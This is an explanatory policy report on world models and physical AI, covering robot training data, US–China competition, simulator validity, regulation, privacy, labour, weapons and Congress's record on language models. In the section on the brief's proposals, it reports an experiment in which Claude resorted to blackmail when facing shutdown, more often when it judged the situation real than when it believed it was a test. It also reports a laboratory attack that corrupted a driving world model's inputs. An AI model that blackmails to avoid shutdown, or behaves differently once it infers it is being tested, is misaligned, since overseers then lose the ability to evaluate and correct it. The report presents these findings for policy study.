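The data could matter more than the profit. LLM developers collected most of their training text from the web, but hardly anyone posts records of what a robot's motors did and what followed, so somebody has to operate a machine to get this action-labelled data. In *The Deployment Gap*, a Wilson Center article, Cheung (2026) describes a cycle in which robots at work produce data, the data improves the models and the hardware, and better robots attract more customers. Zhang and colleagues agree that each deployment adds to a company's advantage.

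The Chinese government is trying to start this cycle. In June 2026 it told provinces and state-owned companies to set up real workplaces for humanoids, aiming to find more than 100 valuable uses by the end of the year and to build the capacity to deploy tens of thousands of robots. State-owned companies can buy robots that don't yet pay for themselves, which gives robot makers data they would otherwise have to wait for.

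The table gives a rough estimate of how much useful data a fleet could produce if each robot works 8 hours a day for 250 days a year, or 2,000 hours. Most of this time is repetitive, and the thousandth hour of moving the same box adds little, so the table shows the totals if 10% or 1% of the recordings are worth keeping. Both percentages are guesses.

| Fleet | Hours of work a year | Useful hours at 10% | Useful hours at 1% |
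|---|---|---|---|
| 120 robots | 240,000 | 24,000 | 2,400 |
| 1,000 robots | 2 million | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| 4,000 robots | 8 million | 800,000 | 80,000 |

For comparison, Nvidia trained GR00T 2 on 23,500 hours of remote-controlled robot data. A training base in Beijing reports having more than 120 robots, and at 10% it could match that total in a year. The largest fleet in the table is about as big as the total number of humanoids that went to factories and warehouses worldwide in the first half of 2026. Even at 1%, it would produce more than three times Nvidia's total every year.

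A fairly small fleet of robots can produce a lot of data by today's standards. China's lead in humanoids could give its companies far more data than they have now, but an American company wouldn't need as many robots as China has to collect a useful amount. A thousand well-chosen robots might be enough for several years of research.

The calculation also assumes that one company can use all the data. But the 4,000 robots come from many makers and have different hands, sensors and software. MERICS notes that the lack of common standards makes datasets hard to share. A factory owner may also refuse to let a robot maker keep recordings of the production line. Large training centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei coordinate data for start-ups, which may make sharing easier.

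What a robot does matters as much as how many hours it runs. A robot that dances at a shopping centre learns little about handling objects. A world model can learn what happens when a grip is too loose from a recording of a robot dropping a cup, but a model that imitates people has little use for that recording.

American companies also have large fleets, but of other kinds of machines. Amazon reports having a million robots, which would work 2 billion hours a year on the same assumptions. Many of them only carry goods across flat warehouse floors, so their recordings wouldn't teach a humanoid to use its hands. But these recordings, like those from self-driving cars, are action-labelled data and could help with navigation and with predicting how people move.

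The cycle is still slow in both countries. TrendForce's *Humanoid Robots Part 2* (2026) says limited production and high prices make it hard to collect data through mass deployment in the near term, even in China. TrendForce expects deployment to begin in factories and warehouses because they are more predictable than homes and raise fewer privacy problems. Data from these sites may be less useful for homes, where conditions vary most.

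### Can video and simulation replace robot data?

Developers have several ways to manage with fewer robots. GR00T 2 and V-JEPA 2 both learned mainly from video, with much less robot data. The Chinese company Galbot prefers artificial data and has built a collection of simulated robot hand grasps, while Unitree uses simulation to train its robots for complex movements. If Chinese companies with easy access to robots choose simulation, it probably has advantages.

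A simulated robot can practise thousands of times at once without breaking anything, but engineers still need real-world measurements to make the simulation accurate. VerWey describes suitable data as expensive to collect, difficult to organize and in some cases non-existent. Simulating how a robot walks on a hard floor is much easier than simulating how its fingers grip a wet cloth. Learned world models could help with soft objects, but only after training on enough recordings of robots or people handling them.

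GR00T 2's big improvement after five demonstrations of a new task suggests how the two sources of data may combine. If this holds more widely, a company would need a robot at the site and a few minutes of a worker's time, but not a huge fleet. That would weaken the data cycle considerably. A large fleet would still be the best way to find rare failures, such as a robot reacting wrongly when a child runs in front of it. A company can't sell home robots until it has dealt with those failures.

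### Is this like 5G?

The United States helped invent 5G but had little part in selling the networks. The American company Qualcomm holds many of the essential patents and designs chips for 5G phones. But by the time operators were installing 5G, no large American company made the radio equipment for their masts. Lucent had merged with France's Alcatel in 2006, Motorola had sold most of its network business in 2011, and Nokia of Finland ended up with both businesses.

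China's Huawei and ZTE sold this equipment at a fraction of Western prices. *America Lost the 5G Race* (Krejsa, Costello and Benich, 2026) describes how US officials warned other governments about security but had no affordable alternative to offer. Much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East bought Chinese equipment, and bans came too late for countries that had already installed it. American operators still built 5G networks, with equipment from Nokia, Sweden's Ericsson and South Korea's Samsung, but the United States lost export sales and influence over other countries' networks.

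If robots follow the same path, American factories will have robots, but many other countries will buy Chinese ones. The price gap makes this quite likely. Krejsa and colleagues, however, are writing about AI models. They fear that cheap Chinese models will win customers from better American ones, in which case the United States could lose the market for the brain as well. They also list differences between AI and 5G, including a wider range of inputs and a market that depends more on consumers.

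A phone network operator that buys a mast commits itself to a supplier for years, because the parts of the network must work together. A factory can buy ten Chinese robots this year and ten Korean ones next year, at least until its software and staff depend on one make. This should make an early Chinese lead in robots easier to reverse. But selling robots may also give a company training data to improve its next model, an advantage Huawei didn't get from selling masts.

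The 5G comparison understates the problem with magnets. Telecom operators that avoided Huawei could buy from large suppliers in allied countries. Robot makers can do the same for gears and screws, but not for magnets.

### Could computing power make up for the lack of robots?

Some experts think the United States already has the advantage that matters most. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026) argues that computing power is likely to decide AI competition. He says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Rhodium Group cites a broader estimate that the United States had 75% of the world's AI computing power in April 2025 and China had 15%. China's share is larger in this estimate partly because it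 counts chips already in use, including many American chips that Chinese companies have bought or smuggled.

Feith is arguing for stricter export controls, and his case is about advanced AI in general. It doesn't directly answer Wald, who assumes that the breakthrough happens and that the United States has the brain. More computing power makes that assumption more likely to hold, but it doesn't produce magnets or gears. It would address Wald's point only if it could replace some of the robots, for example by simulating tasks that would otherwise require real machines. That is plausible for producing training data, but customers will still need robots to do the work.

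American models may also end up running Chinese robots. Nvidia and Meta release robot models openly because they want developers everywhere to use their software. If one of these models is a breakthrough, Unitree could download it as easily as Figure could. American companies could keep their best models private, but they would then give up some of the influence they hope to gain.

World models need robots as well as more data, as Fisher points out, so neither country can rely on a single advantage. The Decoder adds that world models also increase demand for computing power. The United States benefits if computing power limits progress, while China probably benefits if physical data does. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Washington and most of Silicon Valley are betting on larger language models, while Beijing is betting on combining AI with robots.

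Zhang and colleagues say it is uncertain whether China's emphasis on physical data and deployment can reduce its need for advanced computing. Many current robot models are small enough to train on a few dozen processors, so China's chip shortage has probably done them little harm so far. World models that generate video need far more processors, so the shortage would matter more if robots came to depend on them.

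Zhang and colleagues also point out that US export controls focus on computing and leave out physical data and the ability to deploy machines. The controls have largely spared the chips inside robots. UBTech, Unitree, AgiBot and other Chinese makers were among the first to receive Nvidia's newest Jetson module. MERICS thinks Washington may yet restrict such chips as they become more powerful. Restrictions would hurt Chinese robot makers in the short term but give them a strong reason to switch to Chinese chips, and China could retaliate by withholding magnets.

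## What risks do world models add to those of language models?

World models add one risk that language models don't pose in the same form. Engineers use world models in place of the real world to train other machines and check that they are safe, so a mistake in the simulation can affect every machine trained in it. Most of the other risks Wald raised in April exist without world models. World models could make some of them considerably worse, but the evidence for that is mostly forecasts.

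Zhang and colleagues focus their July 2026 brief on this use of world models as substitutes. They argue that rules for language models have mostly dealt with content, such as whether an answer is false or biased. Rules for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, deal with authority, including which actions a program may take and who oversees it. World models raise a question of validity, meaning whether a learned environment matches reality closely enough for its intended use. For testing a car's brakes, a simulated street may be good enough with the wrong brickwork but not with the wrong friction.

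### A car that passes its test and crashes

The brief gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to drive in a world model and then takes its safety test in the same model. If the model understates how easily a car skids in the rain, the car learns to drive too fast on wet roads and still gets a good score.

For example, suppose a car doing 20 m/s (72 km/h) starts to brake 40 m from a stationary lorry. The simulator assumes a friction coefficient of 0.6, but the real road gives only 0.4. A car that brakes from speed v travels v²/(2μg) before it stops. This is the same formula as for the sliding cup, with μ now the friction coefficient between the tyres and the road.

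| Friction (μ) | Distance needed to stop | Result with a 40 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (the simulator) | 34 m | Stops with 6 m to spare |
| 0.48 (20% less) | 42 m | Hits the lorry at 17 km/h |
| 0.4 (the road) | 51 m | Hits the lorry at 33 km/h |

The middle row shows how small the error could be. As little as 0.002 inches (0.05 mm) of water can reduce friction by 20–30%, according to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Driver, Vehicle, and Roadway Characteristics Related to Driving in Wet Weather*. A car could therefore pass a test in a simulator that ignored a thin film of water, but crash on a real wet road.

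The same error distorts the training. A car with 40 m to stop could safely drive at 78 km/h in the simulator but only 64 km/h on the road. A program rewarded for quick journeys would learn to drive at the higher speed.

More testing in the same simulator wouldn't reveal the problem, because the car would keep passing. A second simulator would help only if it didn't have the same error, but models trained on similar videos might well share it. The developers need a measurement from outside the model. Danish road engineers, for example, use the same braking formula with a term for the slope, and take their friction values from measurements on wet, clean roads, according to Trafitec's *Braking distance, friction and behaviour* (2024).

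Conventional simulators can also have the wrong friction, but the error is easier to find and correct in a physics engine than in a learned simulator, whose mistakes may be hard to see. Tran cites a benchmark on which the realism of generated video had almost no relation to its physical accuracy. Bariach, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, writes in the essay *When AI & Human Worlds Collide* that AI systems also tend to lose rare events first, such as a child darting into traffic. These are often the events that matter most for safety.

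World models can mislead people as well as self-driving cars. Fisher worries in his essay that a politician or chief executive who watches an animated forecast will forget that it is only a model. Whoever chose the model's settings may already have preferred the outcome it shows.

### Waymo's simulated floods and a real one

Waymo (2026), a sister company of Google, announced in February that it uses a world model built on Genie 3 to simulate rare events its self-driving cars might meet, such as a tornado, an elephant or a flooded suburban street. Waymo calls simulation one of three pillars of its approach to safety. It doesn't rely on the simulator alone, since its cars had by then also driven nearly 200 million miles on real roads without a driver. But The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that the company published no benchmark results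 or independent evaluations with the announcement.

On 20 April an empty Waymo car slowed down but didn't stop at a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, and the water swept it away, according to The Washington Times (2026). Nobody was hurt. Waymo restricted its cars' operation at places and times with a high risk of flooding, then recalled 3,791 driving systems.

In its recall notice to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026), Waymo reported that the car had detected the flood water. Waymo didn't connect the fault with simulation and left the space for the cause blank, so the incident isn't evidence that its world model was wrong. It does show that a company can simulate floods and still have a car drive into one, and that recall law can deal with a dangerous driving system before anyone has explained the fault.

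Developers' use of world models and the errors in those models' physics are both well documented. But the full sequence in the brief's example, from a flawed simulator to a crash, is still hypothetical.

### Does safety law cover simulators?

European law already addresses the brief's question about validity before a driverless car goes on sale, whereas a recall usually comes after something has gone wrong. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) includes principles for judging whether a simulation is credible enough to support approval of an automated driving system. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), a manufacturer that uses virtual tests must give the official testing body the software, or access to it, on request. The manufacturer must also report any change likely to invalidate the model.

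The United Nations has since taken a similar approach. Its vehicle forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. The draft of one of the two new regulations treated simulation as evidence alongside track and road tests, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

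The validity question is therefore less new to regulators than the brief suggests, at least for cars. It is hard to answer because a learned simulator may get the physics right in one generated street and wrong in the next, so a few successful checks are weaker evidence than they would be for a physics engine. Zhang and colleagues say the science for rigorous audits of these systems doesn't exist yet.

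US law relies less on advance checks. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and federal regulators mostly step in afterwards. The UN rules don't automatically become US law.

Medical devices face stricter checks before they reach patients, including in the United States. The brief suggests that trainee surgeons could rehearse on a simulated body that responds to each movement. Developers could test surgical robots the same way. The US Food and Drug Administration published guidance in 2023 on using computer models as evidence that a device is safe. It covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms but not those that learn purely from data. The agency would still have to approve a surgical robot, but the guidance doesn't explain how the manufacturer can prove that a learned simulator is reliable.

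### Who pays when a machine gets the world wrong?

A person usually decides what to do with a chatbot's answer, while a machine guided by a world model may act before anyone can check its decision. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a hospital logistics system that blocks access to critical equipment. This might happen because the hospital used the system in a setting where nobody had tested it, the operator had too little information to override it, or the manufacturer fitted sensors that the model couldn't handle.

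Finding the cause of a failure could be difficult. Bariach notes that the fault may lie in the program that chooses actions, in the world model's physics, or in how the two interact. Tran considers a JEPA especially opaque because it produces no picture for an investigator to examine.

Product liability law already covers complicated products made by several companies. An injured patient can often claim against the manufacturer without proving which supplier was careless, but must still show that the product was defective. World models are likely to make defects harder to prove and to give the companies more to dispute when they divide the compensation owed. This is a forecast, since the brief cites no lawsuit over a world model.

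Zhang and colleagues want these machines to keep a time-stamped record of what they perceived, inferred and did. Such a record could show that a robot had inferred that a corridor was empty, though not necessarily why. A court may not need to know why to decide who should have prevented an accident.

### What could a robot work out about the people around it?

Cameras and phones already collect a lot about people's movements. World models give companies a reason to collect more, because a useful model of a home or hospital needs detailed recordings of how people move through it. Zhang and colleagues are more concerned about what a system could infer from those recordings. A household robot that fetches the same box of pills every evening could reveal an illness that its owner never mentioned. A world model fed by a city's sensors could keep a constantly updated record of who is where.

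The Decoder reports a related concern that world models' ability to analyse the real world could greatly strengthen surveillance. Zhang and colleagues think the danger is worst in authoritarian countries, where governments face fewer limits on how they use such information. Extensive sensing does exist, but the brief gives no example of a government using a world model to track people.

Privacy law already covers some of this. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation applies to any information about identifiable people, which can include inferences about them. In the United States, protection depends more on the state and the type of data. Zhang and colleagues want the law to cover the profiles companies build as well as the raw recordings, and Bariach also expects existing privacy frameworks to need updating.

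Privacy laws often require companies to collect only the data they need, but developers of world models may not know what they need until the model works. The compromise suggested in the brief is for developers to collect data widely at first, then delete whatever they don't need once they have validated the simulator. A company that updates its simulator every month, though, might never consider it validated, and so might never delete the data.

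World models could also improve privacy. A car company that can generate realistic streets has less need to keep filming real ones, although it still needs some footage to check the simulator.

### Dependence on the seller's simulator

The scarcity of action-labelled data favours companies that already run large fleets of machines. Stanford researchers disagree slightly about which risk matters most. In the August interview with Stanford HAI, Li names this concentration of advantage, and Wald agrees but stresses that governments could come to depend on simulations they can't inspect. Amy Zegart, a political scientist who co-wrote the brief with them, is most worried about national security.

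A city that wants to buy a self-driving shuttle can't safely stage hundreds of near-collisions with children, so it has to simulate them. The best simulator probably belongs to the manufacturer, which knows the shuttle's sensors and past failures. The manufacturer can choose test conditions that its shuttle will pass. Europe's rule on access to simulation tools addresses part of this problem for vehicles, but it wouldn't help a city buying an inspection drone.

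Tran is less sure that a few AI companies will dominate. She expects several frontiers with different leaders, because the operator of a jet engine or a chemical plant has data that an AI laboratory can't replace with computing power. If she is right, no single company will control world models as a whole, but a hospital or an airport may still have only one realistic supplier.

### Physical jobs

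Language models mostly affect office work. Zhang and colleagues expect world models to extend automation to jobs such as driving, warehouse work and construction, where conditions change too much for conventional robots. Waymo's cars already do a driver's job in several cities. For other jobs, automation by world models is mostly a forecast. The humanoid robots in Chinese factories are slow, which suggests that it won't reach all these jobs at once.

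The brief also warns that when a simulator records how a crane operator lifts a load, the operator's knowledge passes to the company that built the simulator, and the employer may eventually be unable to do the job without that company. Robot makers have already begun to collect such knowledge, for example in the first-person videos used to train GR00T 2.

Laws on vehicle safety, product liability and privacy do little for someone whose job disappears. Employment law and collective bargaining can affect how a company introduces the machines. Zhang and colleagues say workers should perhaps have a role in that process, but they don't propose a specific right or a retraining scheme. This is surprising because Wald listed labour markets among his main concerns.

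### Weapons and false confidence

Drones in Ukraine show why armies might want world models. Jamming of satellite navigation is well documented there, and drones can cope with it only crudely. Tran says older ones estimate their position from their own motion, and newer ones try to match camera images to the ground below. Tran forecasts that a world model could give a drone a much better picture of its surroundings from its own sensors.

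Zhang and colleagues expect world models to make such machines cheaper as well as more capable. That could help the United States and its allies build large numbers of them, but it could also help countries and armed groups that can't afford expensive weapons today.

Tran goes further than the brief on weapons design. Governments already simulate nuclear and hypersonic weapons with secret software checked against decades of real tests. She argues that a general world model could reduce the need for test sites and specialists, and so help less capable states develop advanced weapons quickly. It could also help attackers predict the physical effects of interfering with a power station or factory, which is often harder than breaking into its computers.

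These are serious possibilities, but the argument about weapons design has a problem, because a state without test data has no good way of knowing whether its simulator is right. Tran accepts that real tests would still be necessary. Current models still get everyday physics wrong, so they are unlikely to be reliable about hypersonic flight, where public data is scarce.

That unreliability creates a different danger, which Zhang and colleagues call false readiness. An army might rehearse an invasion in a simulator, win easily, and then attack with too much confidence. The less accurate the simulators are, the less they help with weapons design and the more likely they are to mislead commanders. The dangers described in the two reports therefore partly offset each other, although a model could be accurate enough for drones and still be misleading about a whole war.

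Enemies could also deliberately corrupt a simulator. Tran describes an experiment from February 2026 in which researchers altered the spatial data that a driving world model received. The model then produced videos that looked normal but had missing vehicles or misaligned lanes, and evaluators judged up to 55% of the attacks successful. Training on these videos reduced performance at planning a route through traffic by about 20%. This is one of the better-documented risks, though it has been documented only in a laboratory.

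The brief's most worrying scenario is a crisis between two countries whose machines follow different, secret rules. One side might require an officer's approval before its drones respond to an approaching ship, and the other might not. A manoeuvre that one side meant as a warning could then trigger an attack within seconds. Autonomous weapons could cause this without world models. World models would add to the danger mainly by making it practical to use more of these weapons with less supervision.

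The US Department of Defense requires operational tests of AI systems, including tests against an adversary's interference. But according to Tran, its manual doesn't address whether the simulated world used to train a system was trustworthy. She considers this the most important gap for world models. Zhang and colleagues say something similar about civilian systems.

### Would people retreat into virtual worlds?

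Fisher's prediction that some people won't want to leave home has the least evidence. He points to gaming and social media as early signs in his essay, but gives no figures. World models could make virtual worlds more absorbing by generating places and characters that respond to each user, but for now Genie 4's sessions are too short for anyone to retreat into.

Research on video games offers some support for a limited version of his claim, though it doesn't cover world models. The World Health Organization recognizes gaming disorder, in which a person loses control over gaming and continues, normally for at least a year, despite serious harm to work, education or relationships. It also says studies suggest that only a small proportion of players are affected. So heavy use of virtual worlds can be harmful, but most people who enjoy them don't withdraw from ordinary life.

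According to *Masters of the Metaverse*, the philosopher David Chalmers compares moving into a virtual world to emigration and thinks it may often be reasonable. People could meet, work and shop there. His argument is about what virtual worlds might become over centuries, and it doesn't help someone who can't stop playing today. But it suggests that the hours people spend in a virtual world are a poor measure of harm. It matters more whether they can leave when they want to and what they neglect while they are there.

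The laws that apply to cars and medical devices barely cover this problem. Consumer and child-protection rules for games and social media are more relevant, and governments could extend them if evidence of harm appears. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss the problem.

### What the brief proposes

Zhang and colleagues want safeguards to become stricter as a system gets closer to physical action or to decisions that affect safety. Their most basic proposal is better measurement, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the US government, working out shared ways to test world models. Agencies that know a particular industry would define the conditions to test, such as heavy rain for cars. Tran notes that NIST's existing guidance on generative AI covers some of the relevant risks but was written mainly with language models in mind.

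The brief also calls for evaluators who are independent of the developer and choose the test conditions themselves. The choice of conditions matters because even an independent laboratory would find nothing wrong with the car in the wet-road example if it used the manufacturer's simulator and list of tests.

Independent tests may still fail if a machine behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Tran cites an Anthropic experiment in which the company's language model Claude faced shutdown in a fictional setting. Claude resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the cases where it concluded that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those where it thought it was being tested. Tran fears that an agent with a good world model would be better at telling tests from real situations. Better simulators could also help evaluators build more convincing tests.

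The remaining proposals use public money. Government-funded researchers would share robot recordings and simulation environments, so that universities and small companies could build and check world models too. Zegart told Stanford HAI that every relevant federal purchase should require independent testing, access to the simulator and real-world trials. This requirement could take effect faster than a new law, but it would apply only to products the government buys.

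### Does this go too far, or not far enough?

The brief rejects a "rigid regulatory playbook" as premature because the technology is young and changing quickly. This is a good argument against regulating by type of model. A law with separate thresholds for renderers, simulators and planners would soon be out of date, since developers are already combining all three in one model. Companies could also describe a product as whichever type had the easiest rules.

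Bariach warns that excessive precaution in regulating world models would itself be a moral failure, because they could make roads safer and let surgical robots practise before they operate on anyone. Strict testing requirements could also increase the concentration that the brief wants to prevent, because Nvidia can afford independent testing more easily than a start-up can.

People who want more regulation can point to the brief's finding that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use. The brief doesn't call for a ban on such use in the meantime, but relies on existing safety regimes to keep requiring rigorous field tests. That answer is reasonable for medical devices but weaker for cars in the US, which manufacturers can sell without federal approval.

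Tran suggests that regulators may have to rely more on monitoring, recalls and liability once a product is in use, because some flaws won't show up before then. The Waymo recall is encouraging, but the car involved was empty. Recalls work best when the first failure is minor, and nobody can count on that with a surgical robot or an armed drone.

The UN rules offer a middle course. The draft that Sidley analysed required manufacturers to demonstrate safety through audits and several kinds of testing, but didn't set fixed performance scores. The FIA, the international motoring federation, supports the rules but calls them the beginning of a framework that will need continued refinement in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). They still show that a binding rule can be flexible. Congress could require companies to prove that a simulator is fit for its purpose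 without deciding whether it should work like Genie or like V-JEPA 2.

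## Did Washington ignore language models before ChatGPT?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Congress had already passed a national AI law, and the government had just restricted exports of AI chips to China. But neither measure was specifically about language models, even though researchers had published clear warnings about such models. So the first half of Wald's comparison is broadly right if it refers only to language models.

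### What had experts told Washington?

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up in 2018, delivered its final report. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), the report opened with the message that the government was not organized or resourced to win a technology competition against a committed rival, and was not ready to defend the country against AI-enabled threats. This message was about AI in general, and a policymaker could accept it without knowing about GPT-3, the text-writing model that OpenAI had introduced in 2020.

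Other warnings that year were specific. In May, Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues (2021) at CSET reported that a model like GPT-3 could greatly reduce the work of writing disinformation and help it reach more people. In September, Breaking Defense (2021), which covers the military, reported CSET's experiments under a Washington dateline and repeated the researchers' description of the technology as "autocomplete on steroids".

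In August, more than 100 researchers, most of them at Stanford, published a long report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). They coined the term "foundation models" for models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. GPT-3 was a leading example. The researchers had two main worries. First, companies were about to deploy these models widely, but nobody understood well how they worked or when they would fail. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a written prompt, an ability its developers had neither trained for nor expected. Second, so many products relied on the same few models that a flaw in one model could spread to all the products built on it. Google's search engine, with four billion users, already depended partly on the language model BERT.

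Axios covered the warning on the day it came out, in *AI's shaky foundations* (2021), so it was easy to find. But the warning's introduction made few requests of Congress. It proposed no law, and called for much more rigorous testing of models in use, professional norms for deciding when a model is safe to release, and public money for academic computing.

Congress also heard from a developer of language models in June 2019, when Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, testified at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on deepfakes. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 four months earlier and held back the full version for fear of misuse, but the hearing was mostly about faked video.

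### Is there a record of Wald's warning?

Wald's statement that he warned Congress and was ignored rests on his own recollection. He may well have given the warning in private meetings, which were part of his job. The closest public evidence is a boot camp for congressional staff that he helped organize at Stanford in August 2022.

The programme, Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), lists 16 numbered sessions over three days, on subjects from deepfakes to climate change. One of them, held 16 weeks before ChatGPT came out, was an hour on foundation models. Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani, two of the leading contributors to the 2021 report, explained how companies build these models and what unexpected consequences they can have. According to Stanford HAI's *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022), Liang said big technology companies were racing to build giant models,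 and that the race was leading them to keep their best models and their data private.

Some congressional offices had therefore heard a good account of the technology before the public did. But only about 25 staffers attended the boot camp, and Congress has 535 voting members. It is also hard to say that the staffers ignored a warning, because the boot camp wasn't designed to give one. Wald told VentureBeat in 2023 that its purpose was to help people think critically about AI, not to "tell them what to do".

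The proposals Wald published in those years address a different problem, mainly how to give researchers outside the big companies the means to work on AI. Stanford HAI's profile of him lists a 2021 publication on a national AI research resource and a 2022 one on an international research institute. Congress was partly receptive, having ordered a study of a national resource before the 2021 publication came out, but it was slow to follow through. In November 2024 Wald was still urging it to pass the CREATE AI Act, which Stanford HAI's *A Plan To Democratize Access To Powerful AI Tools* traces to HAI's own proposal.

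### What did the government do before ChatGPT?

| Date | Action | Connection with language models |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | The National AI Initiative Act becomes law. It creates a White House office to coordinate AI research and orders work on a research resource and a risk framework. | Covers AI in general |
| June 2021 | The government appoints a task force to plan the research resource. | Could help universities study large models |
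| March 2022 | NIST publishes the first draft of its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. | Covers all kinds of AI; NIST adds guidance on generative AI in 2024 |
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. | Covers the chips that developers use to train large models, but is aimed mainly at China's military and supercomputers |

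None of these measures set rules for a company that released a language model in the United States. NIST's framework was voluntary, and the chip controls limited what Chinese developers could buy.

Still, general preparation was useful. NIST had spent more than a year on its framework when ChatGPT appeared, and it published the final version two months later. The agency could then adapt the framework to generative AI instead of starting from nothing. A government can prepare for AI without predicting which kind will succeed, but officials who had prepared this way could still be surprised by a chatbot. Tran writes that the rapid progress of language models "astounded the public and policymakers alike".

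### More attention, but little law

Congress tried to catch up in the summer of 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organized three AI briefings for all senators. The first two covered how the technology works and its effects on national security, and government experts spoke at the third, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators hear from government officials at Schumer’s third briefing on AI* (2023). The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* adds that senators received their first classified briefing devoted solely to AI.

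Senators also wanted experts in their offices. The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff joined a "Rapid Response AI Cohort" that a science fellowship placed in Congress. She interviewed on 15 August 2023, received an offer three days later and flew to Washington on 30 August to advise Senator Mark Kelly (Wagstaff, 2026). Applications for Stanford's boot camp rose by 40% that year. LegiStorm, which tracks congressional staff, counted 32 participants, up from 24 in 2022. Wald told VentureBeat that the staffers' knowledge gap was still "fairly significant", but said they knew they had a lot to learn.

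Few binding rules followed. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images made with AI, but it regulates the people who publish them and the platforms that host them, not the models.

Congress also considered stopping the states from regulating AI. In the summer of 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a temporary pause on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress again, this time for a federal framework that would override state laws. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) described the framework as unlikely to pass, partly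 because Congress was busy with the Iran war and government funding.

In June Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme for evaluating advanced models, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported. By September dozens of lawmakers in both parties were promoting proposals after "years of limited actions", according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) also found lawmakers more willing to regulate, but no quick way to do it. In October, almost four years after ChatGPT's release, *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) described Congress and the president as "far from consensus" on the government's role.

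### Would earlier attention have changed much?

These four years make it doubtful that Congress would have regulated language models if it had listened in 2021. Nearly everyone in Congress must have known about ChatGPT after 2023, yet Congress still passed no general law. Senators knew what the pause would do when they rejected it 99–1. They have found it much harder to agree on rules of their own, on whether those rules should replace state laws, and on how much the rules might slow American companies down.

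Earlier attention could have helped with measures that needed less agreement. Congress could have funded the research resource sooner, and NIST could have started earlier on tests for language models. Congressional offices could have hired experts before they urgently needed them. Congress might also have required companies to disclose more about their models, which would have addressed Liang's complaint about secrecy. Such a requirement would probably have been easier to pass in 2021, when the companies had less money at stake.

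A law passed in 2021 could also have addressed the wrong risk. Much of the early concern about GPT-3 was over automated disinformation. Rules written to prevent it might have done little about AI agents, which can send emails or change files without producing anything false.

Lack of knowledge can also make agreement harder. Staff who can't assess a technical claim have to trust whoever briefs them, often a company with an interest in the outcome. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, published in 2026, argues that Congress needs its own experts so that it relies less on industry briefings and fellows. Congress evidently still lacked this knowledge after three years of briefings and boot camps.

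### What had lawmakers heard about physical AI by April 2026?

Wald says many lawmakers today don't know what a world model is. His institute's page on the Politico feature, *America Isn't Prepared For World Models*, describes his remarks more mildly, saying that many policymakers or officials need to better understand these technologies and their implications.

In a survey of 2,060 senior staffers in Congress, the administration and federal agencies by the research firm Penta Group, six in ten said they used AI at least once a day, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. They mostly used it for background research and for writing and editing. This suggests that many officials are now familiar with language models, but it doesn't show how familiar they are with world models.

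Congressional hearings show that lawmakers had at least heard about physical AI:

- In June 2025 a House committee on competition with China saw a clip of Chinese robot dogs, according to the blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. But the bill that two members announced at the hearing was about models like the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. It would ban federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models, according to the transcript from U.S. Congress (2025).
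- In September 2025 Turner Lee (2025), of the Brookings Institution, told Congress that AI was moving into the "physical world" through robots in manufacturing and transport, with possible effects on jobs.
- In April 2026, the month of the warning, the head of a trade association for makers of uncrewed vehicles told a House Science subcommittee that an era of "embodied AI — or physical AI" was beginning. He too described AI as the brain, according to Nextgov's *US needs to flesh out strategy to counter China’s robotics advances* (2026).

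Members also received information outside hearings. In May 2025 every member of the House got a letter that described the state of robotics and invited them to join the Congressional Robotics Caucus. That December, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) listed 13 of the 435 representatives as caucus members. One of the caucus's chairs, Jay Obernolte, later co-wrote a draft law of nearly 270 pages on advanced AI models, so at least one influential member follows both subjects.

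This evidence is about robots and physical AI, and it doesn't show whether anyone had explained world models to these members. A representative could know that China sells more humanoid robots without knowing that a car can be trained to brake on streets generated by a world model.

### Is history repeating itself?

The warning comes partly from people who contributed to the 2021 report on foundation models. Four of them, including Li, also co-wrote the July 2026 brief on world models. In the 2021 report's chapter on robots, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the main obstacle to foundation models for robotics was getting enough data of the right form, and suggested that ordinary videos of people might help. Five years later, Nvidia used such videos on a large scale for GR00T 2.

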